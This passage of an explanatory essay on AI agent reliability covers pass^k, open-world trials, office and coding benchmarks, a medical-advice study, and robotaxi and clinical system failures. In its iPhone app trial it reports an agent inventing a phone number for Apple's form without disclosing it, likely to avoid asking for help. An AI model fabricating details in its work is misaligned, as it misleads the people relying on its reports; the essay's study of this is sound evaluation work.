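Outcome consistency hardly changed, yet the number of tasks that an operator could have handed over rose from at most three to 18 or 19. The formula doesn't reflect this improvement because it treats success and failure symmetrically. Accuracies of 20.5% and 79.5% are equally far from one half, so the weak model can score as well by failing consistently as the strong one does by succeeding consistently. Outcome consistency measures whether the agent repeats itself, as intended, but not how much reliable work it can do, which pass^k measures.

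Five tasks with mixed results out of 26 is still a lot for an airline that wants to run the agent without supervision. The agent would also fail some tasks on a fourth or tenth attempt after solving them three times, so the number of tasks solved every time is probably an overestimate.

### Whether greater capability will bring reliability

Some people would reply that reliability needs no separate attention because it will follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely be confident about everything. But they consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

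The reply is stronger than they allow. The inequality for pass^k implies that an agent with 99% accuracy has a pass^8 of at least $0.99^8$, or about 92%, even if its mistakes are completely random. The agents in the table also became more reliable as they became more accurate. A shop whose requests stay the same is unaffected when researchers move on to harder tests.

An agent with high accuracy rarely fails, but a rare failure can still do a lot of damage. The accuracy figure also applies only to the wording and conditions of the test. For a business with many customers, even 99% may not be enough. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds a year, it will get about 100 of them wrong, and nobody can predict which ones.

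In their essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stopped being a separate concern. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They admit that they could be wrong, and that reliability would be perfect in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. But they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

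The study doesn't show which of these forecasts is right or how long the gap will last. It used one harness for each benchmark, and a better one might make the same models more consistent. It also turned off randomness, which may have made some models look more consistent than they would be in a product. The newest models it covers date from the spring of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Its evidence does show that an operator shouldn't assume a system is reliable just because its accuracy has risen.

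Improving a model can even disrupt a working division of labor between the model and staff. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares versions of an agent by counting which tasks each solves on every run, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. Suppose the shop's supplier updates the model, and 30 of the 500 requests become reliable while 12 stop being so. The test statistic is $(30-12)^2/(30+12) \approx 7.7$, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. But the staff no longer check those 12 kinds of request, because the old model always got them right. After every update, the shop has to repeat the test and check which requests changed as well as whether the total rose.

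## Trying the system under real working conditions

Every test of the refund agent so far has used requests that somebody wrote and marked in advance. Real work also brings customers who stop replying, a payment system that logs the agent out, and forms that nobody mentioned. To learn how an agent handles these, evaluators have to try it on real work or a close imitation.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic of these trials. In an open-world evaluation, an AI agent gets a long, realistic task, usually in a live setting, and evaluators judge the agent by closely studying what it did. These evaluations tend to differ from benchmarks in five ways.

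| Dimension | Typical agent benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the world | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many dependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
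| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

A trial can count as open-world without matching every row of the table. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude managed a small office shop involved real customers and money. In another Anthropic experiment, Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the experiment as open-world because it was a single long task that people examined in detail.

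### Why a benchmark can err in both directions

If evaluators can specify a task precisely enough to score it automatically, developers can also train a model on similar tasks. The model may then do well on the test and much worse on messier work. The scoring can also reward behavior that is harmful in practice. On a multiple-choice medical exam, a model gains marks by guessing whenever the answer is uncertain, but a doctor who relies on the model would be better off knowing that the answer was uncertain.

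Other features of benchmarks make agents look worse than they are. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, or because a service limits how many requests it can make. Benchmarks also usually give agents far less than the roughly $20,000 spent on the compiler experiment, because nobody can afford to spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks. The same score can be too high for some reasons and too low for others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

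In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent carry on. Kapoor and colleagues want such trials to find the most that agents can achieve with plenty of resources and some help. What agents can do today only at great expense may soon be cheap, and an early demonstration gives companies and governments time to prepare. This is a sensible aim for a policymaker, but the refund shop needs to know how the agent will do on an ordinary day when nobody is there to help.

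### Publishing an iPhone app

For their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running on a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Benchmarks had already tested whether models can write code, so the researchers were more interested in the administrative steps that follow: signing the app with the right certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in compliance forms and getting through Apple's review. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

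In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted the app to Apple, which approved it ten days later.

People had to step in five times. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame the agent for four of these. Apple blocks software from clicking through its two-factor login dialogs, the researchers had to approve the public release, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault. It lost track of the login details the researchers had supplied and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent searched its files, found a stored key in a hidden folder, and used it to keep monitoring the review.

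The researchers discovered a more worrying failure only when they read the logs later. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, although it had asked about the login details. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was published would have counted this as a success. The researchers suspect that their instructions may have contributed, since an agent told that people are counting its requests for help has a reason to avoid asking. A shop that tells its refund agent to bother staff as little as possible could encourage the same behaviour.

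The trial cost about $1,000, but developing and submitting the app cost only $25. Almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes, rather than OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through and unprompted, it handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. Setting up the trial also took roughly eight hours of people's time and $50 in model use. That setup would be a noticeable burden for an honest developer who wants one app, but a spammer could spread it over thousands. The team therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing its results.

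The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so publication is only a rough measure of quality. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

The usual summary of the trial is that the agent needed one avoidable intervention, which is the right figure for judging what the model can do. But a business running the same agent would also have to restart it after a crash and deal with the login dialogs, so the relevant figure for planning staff time is five interventions.

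### How much a single case can show

One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. By the usual 95% standard, a single success at publishing an app rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent with a 5% rate would succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty. If evaluators try many tasks and report only the ones that worked, a reported success doesn't rule out even rates below 5%.

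Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and list other limits. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so a few runs aren't enough to rank models. The internet changes, so a trial can't be repeated exactly, and an agent tested a year later may find a published solution to its task. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so evaluators can't be sure of finding everything important in them. People who help an agent past an obstacle may end up doing part of its task, so the researchers want evaluators to record every intervention and publish the logs.

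Still, one success refutes the claim that agents can't do something at all. It is harder to agree on what the agent has done. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those from the standard GCC compiler with its optimizations turned off, and eventually, bug fixes tended to break something else. Admirers compared the result with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with the work of a competent compiler engineer. Both were right about the compiler, and they could have avoided much of the argument if the experiment's purpose had been clear. Kapoor and colleagues' first recommendation is to state beforehand what ability an experiment is meant to measure.

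### Research papers marked by experts on the same question

Anyone can easily check whether an app is in the store, but no such check exists for good research. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and reported the acceptances. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider these acceptances weak evidence, partly because a developer can submit many papers and never mention the rejections. Reviewers also often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

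Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked original authors to review the results as they would conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting distribution shift in models that make predictions from tabular data.

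Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem that people had to solve was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

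The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, dropping ideas so quickly left them with the least interesting ones. The agent working on distribution shift tried a few signals from inside a model, found none useful, and concluded that no useful ones existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

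The agents could ask a second AI system to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the papers needed better data or a different approach. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

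The two rejections alone prove very little. An agent with a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The collaborators had predicted a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and on that estimate two rejections would happen about half the time. How badly the papers failed, and why, is better evidence. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that can't explain why both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

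The result covers only models from the middle of 2026, and the team plans to test newer ones. It also applies only to research without a fixed target. Agents have beaten experts at improving a known metric, such as the speed of training a small model, and nobody knows how much AI research consists of such work. In both cases the agents would have scored well on a benchmark of engineering skill, but the benchmark would not have detected what the reviewers objected to.

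### Tests built from office work

Trials like these are too expensive to run on every new model, so several groups have built benchmarks from realistic office work. The results vary greatly with how much of the work each test includes.

The most favourable results come from GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built from tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. The researchers reported that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of the documents and other work they produced. But as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* explains, models get one attempt at each task, with clear requirements and no exchange with colleagues or clients. They also receive the information they need, whereas employees often spend much of the day looking for it.

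The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as designs and animations. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At the index's launch in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on only 2.5% of projects. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on tasks from investment banking, consulting and law in simulated workplaces with files and software. At its launch in January, the best model succeeded on 24% of tasks.

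Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But they think even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, and deciding that is a large part of many jobs.

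Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a newer test in which the AI system must find out more for itself. The test has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. The system must produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation from a mass of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data, some of which contradict each other. A marking scheme lists the requirements for each task, including some hidden in the files. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks.

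This figure makes the model look worse than its average work would. An agent with an independent 70% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten less than 3% of the time, yet a manager might still find its drafts useful. The launch results also include no score for human professionals, who would surely miss some of the hidden requirements too, so we can't tell from the 3% how far the model is from a person. But with a score that low, somebody would have to check nearly everything the model produced before sending it to a client.

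The stronger models met requirements about 55% of the time when the instructions alone were enough, but only about 40% of the time when a requirement depended on five or more files. Weaker models often missed files or handed in nothing usable. Stronger ones more often produced a finished piece of work that left out some requirements, and a busy manager could easily overlook the omissions. Newer models now lead the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, but the ranking is relative and doesn't show how many tasks they complete in full.

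On narrower office tasks, current models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* tests reasoning over long professional documents, and the best model meets every criterion on 33.4% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* tests models on the kind of numerical questions that a business analyst answers from spreadsheets and documents. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 62.5% of them right in all five attempts. No model has an average success rate above 71.3%, so at least 87% of Astra's successes come from questions that it gets right every time, which makes it quite consistent on this kind of work.

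### GDPx and the people who supplied it

The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026 as a successor to GDPval. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, software, law and finance, and normally allows eight hours for a task. In the finance example that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

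The best model, Opus, scored 12%. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, this score is an average over three attempts, every field counts equally, and some fields award partial marks, so news reports are not quite right to say that the model completed 12% of the tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that no model scored anything in law and only Gemini scored anything in finance. Opus therefore got zero in two of the eleven fields and must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine.

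The ranking depends on more than skill. Safety filters stopped Opus and Astra from doing some of the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and without those three fields, Astra comes first. SemiAnalysis attributes Gemini's lead in biology to looser filters. Where possible, each model also ran in its own company's harness, so the scores compare whole products rather than models alone. For someone choosing a tool for chip design, the chip design score is more useful than the overall ranking.

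The fourteen start-ups that wrote the test's tasks also have a commercial interest in its results, because they sell training data to AI companies. Failures by the best models help these firms sell data that might improve the scores, so they have a reason to make the tasks hard or to choose fields where their own data would help. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time, but those are its own checks. The tasks may still be fair, but this conflict of interest is a reason for outside experts to attempt them, especially in law, where every model scored zero. Those scores could mean that the work is beyond the models or that something is wrong with the marking.

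### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would accept

In software, researchers can more directly compare an automatic score with the judgment of the people who would use the work. Kapoor and colleagues cite *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study in which METR asked maintainers to judge fixes that pass the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes go into a shared project.

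Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. Because maintainers' decisions vary, they also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes broke other parts of the program or didn't fully solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written, which matters to maintainers because someone will have to change the code later.

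METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. A company whose staff review every change might get much more from the same agent.

OpenAI's audits of this benchmark found the opposite fault, tests that rejected correct fixes. The same test can have both faults, since it can require an unimportant function name without checking whether the code is readable. A SWE-bench score can therefore underestimate how often an agent solves the problem and overestimate how often it writes something a project would use. Evaluators have started to address the overestimate. FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the AI company Cognition that Artificial Analysis now runs, has 132 tasks in real projects and grades each change on whether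 a maintainer would accept it.

### Medical advice for members of the public

In all these trials the agent works mostly by itself, but many people use AI by talking to it. The result then depends on what they tell it and what they do with its answer. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with another group in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026.

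The trial had 1,298 participants in Britain and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant read a description of someone's symptoms and circumstances, then had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from caring for it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

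| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so this result can't be due to less knowledgeable people choosing to rely on AI.

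Communication failed in both directions. Participants often left out details that mattered. One, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the models' answers. When two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

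Even when the model suggested a correct condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, usually among several possibilities, and participants had to work out which one fitted. Fewer than 34.5% of their answers named a relevant condition, so they must have left out nearly half of those correct suggestions. Improving the model's medical knowledge wouldn't help them much with that choice.

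A system meant to advise the public needs to do what a doctor does, which includes asking where it hurts and making sure that the patient understands the answer. An exam that supplies all the symptoms doesn't test those skills. The participants therefore aren't necessarily to blame for the worse results, even though the models did well when they had all the facts.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions could do better. But neither limitation makes the benchmarks a better guide, because the researchers found that scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how people would do with the same models.

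They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, and the simulated conversations didn't predict the failures either. That is a problem for tests such as τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer, and for any shop that tests its refund agent in the same way. A simulated customer tends to give the order number when the agent asks for it. To learn how the agent handles customers who don't, the shop could let it talk to a random sample of real customers, have staff approve each refund before it is paid, and compare the results with those of customers who dealt with staff from the start.

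## Failures of vehicles and medical systems in use

A shop that tries its refund agent on real customers under supervision will catch some problems, but others may appear only after the agent has worked alone for months. Cars and hospital software have a longer record of such failures than office agents do, and because lives were at stake, investigators have studied some of them closely. Most involve at least one of these four types:

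1. The system met a situation that its tests did not contain. The refund agent gets its first claims for a product that the manufacturer has recalled.
2. The test measured something other than the goal. The agent learned to match last year's decisions by staff, but the staff were often wrong.
3. The system and the people around it didn't work well together. The agent sends doubtful claims to an employee who approves everything.
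4. The system acted skilfully on a wrong reading of the situation or the task. The agent mistakes a complaint about a late parcel for a return and processes the return flawlessly.

One failure can belong to several types, since unfamiliar situations are easy to misread. Distinguishing the types still helps because they need different fixes. For example, adding test cases won't help much if the employee reviewing the system's output approves everything.

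### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route that Uber had mapped in detail. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg.

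| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
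| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected her early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed the classification, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new object standing still. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

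The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The car was going 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

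Uber let the software brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. At those limits, a car going 45 mph needs about 140 feet to stop. The Uber car was 243 feet from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped if the software had predicted her path correctly. The software failed mainly because it misread what she was doing. An untested situation is a less convincing explanation, because pedestrians were not rare there. The city counted 66 in one day, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

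Human oversight of the system failed too. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the company could have checked recordings to see whether operators were paying attention but rarely did.

Uber afterwards made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and let it brake hard to reduce the harm from a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. But the engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software, so the result, like a score on questions from the training data, is weak evidence of how the system would handle other unusual pedestrians.

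### The Cruise car that pulled over

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her forward about 20 feet. Cruise said the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

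Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found errors in the car's system about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Because of these serious errors, the car pulled out of traffic, which would have been sensible after a minor side collision. Tests could easily have missed such an unusual situation, but nobody would have needed to predict it to give the car a cautious rule, such as staying where it is after hitting a person until somebody has looked underneath.

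California suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, and Cruise later changed how its software responds to collisions. A law firm's report, which Cruise paid for, criticized the company's executives for taking an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). Cruise eventually shut down its robotaxi service.

### Waymo and the school buses

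Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. That autumn, they began to pass school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

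Waymo explained the cause to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no such trouble until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. A car would then stop for a school bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on.

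This was another misreading, and an update had introduced it. The miles Waymo drove before August were therefore little evidence of how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case in September, and the company had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

Violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. Its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but on this account the car was right to stop at first, and its exchange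 with the worker who was supposed to help it led to the violation.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Later improvements may explain this, but the period also includes the summer holidays, when there are far fewer school buses to pass.

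Human drivers break this law often. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had people at the wheel. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that it handles school buses better than people do, and that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. Testing that claim requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Austin had documented 23 violations by Waymos about halfway through the school year, or roughly 45 a year at that pace. Compared with 10,000 human violations a year, Waymo's cars would match the human rate if they accounted for about one in 220 encounters with stopped buses, and would do worse than people if they accounted for fewer. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole country and doesn't give its share of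 encounters in Austin.

### Cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and this usually worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and cars sat at intersections with their hazard lights on.

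Such a system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose ten workers can each answer 60 requests an hour, for a total of 600. At 400 requests an hour, cars seldom wait long. At 900, the queue grows by 300 every hour, so after two hours a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits an hour. Testing one car at one dark signal would never reveal this. Dark signals were familiar, but a whole fleet had not faced them together on this scale.

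The stalled cars got in the way of the emergency response. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote workers deal with each car separately. Later public hearings revealed that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day and that people had to remove about 60 by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation.

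Waymo said it adopted its confirmation rule in its early days, out of caution, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they need less help. That deals with dark signals, but another emergency might cause many cars to request help for a different reason. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants backup remote staff for such events.

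### Freeways and floods

Waymo's robotaxis began using California freeways in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones in April and May 2026, and that seven cars did so on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes didn't recognize the construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, a problem that better recognition wouldn't fix.

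Waymo stopped its freeway service in May, recalled the software in June and resumed the service in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless service there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

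Waymo dealt with floods differently. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. While working on a permanent fix, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Keeping a system out of a situation can protect people sooner than new software can, provided the operator can recognize the situation in advance, but it doesn't make the system more competent.

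Waymo made fixes to how its vehicles handle school buses and construction zones, and similar violations followed in both cases. Engineers can check a fix against known incidents, but the better test is how often the fault recurs on the road.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

None of this shows that Waymo's cars crash more than people do, and the evidence suggests that they crash much less. Kusano and colleagues (2025), many of them Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed study called *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Serious crashes are rare, so the last figure is uncertain, and the true reduction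 could be as low as about 40%. (Deaths are rarer still, and it takes far more driving to compare them.)

Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes, but this figure comes from the company, not the study. NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

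This is strong evidence of competence at ordinary driving in those cities, whether or not the software understands anything. Passengers benefit from fewer crashes either way. But the result applies only to the driving that Kusano and colleagues studied, which ended before Waymo offered public freeway rides. It doesn't show how the system would perform around freeway construction crews.

A crash rate also leaves out some of what a city wants from its drivers. The rate does not rise when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or when it blocks a fire engine. Treating the crash rate as a measure of good driving in general would be the second kind of mistake, in which the measure differs from the goal.

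Even an actual collision can be hard to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver, according to the company's model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only reactions after the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph past double-parked cars at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

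### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Hospitals and clinics provide clearer cases of failures caused by something other than the model. Google developed a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In a 2019 test on stored photographs of Thai patients, the system found about 97% of the cases that needed referral, while trained human graders found 74%.

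In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied the system's use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly and with many patients waiting. In the first six months, the system rejected about 21% of 1,838 images because they weren't clear enough to assess. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the clinics had to upload each image.

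Rejecting blurred photographs was the right precaution, but after each rejection the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason. The test on stored photographs couldn't have revealed these problems because it didn't include the clinics' working conditions or the consequences of a rejection. As in the trial of medical advice for the public, the model could do well on complete, clean information and still help little in practice.

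After its poor start, the system proved usable in a larger study of live screening at nine Thai sites, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022. It found 91% of the cases that threatened patients' sight, while retina specialists who checked the same images found 85%. The system and the specialists had similar rates of false alarms.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of American hospitals scored each patient's risk of sepsis using a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. Epic had reported that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5).

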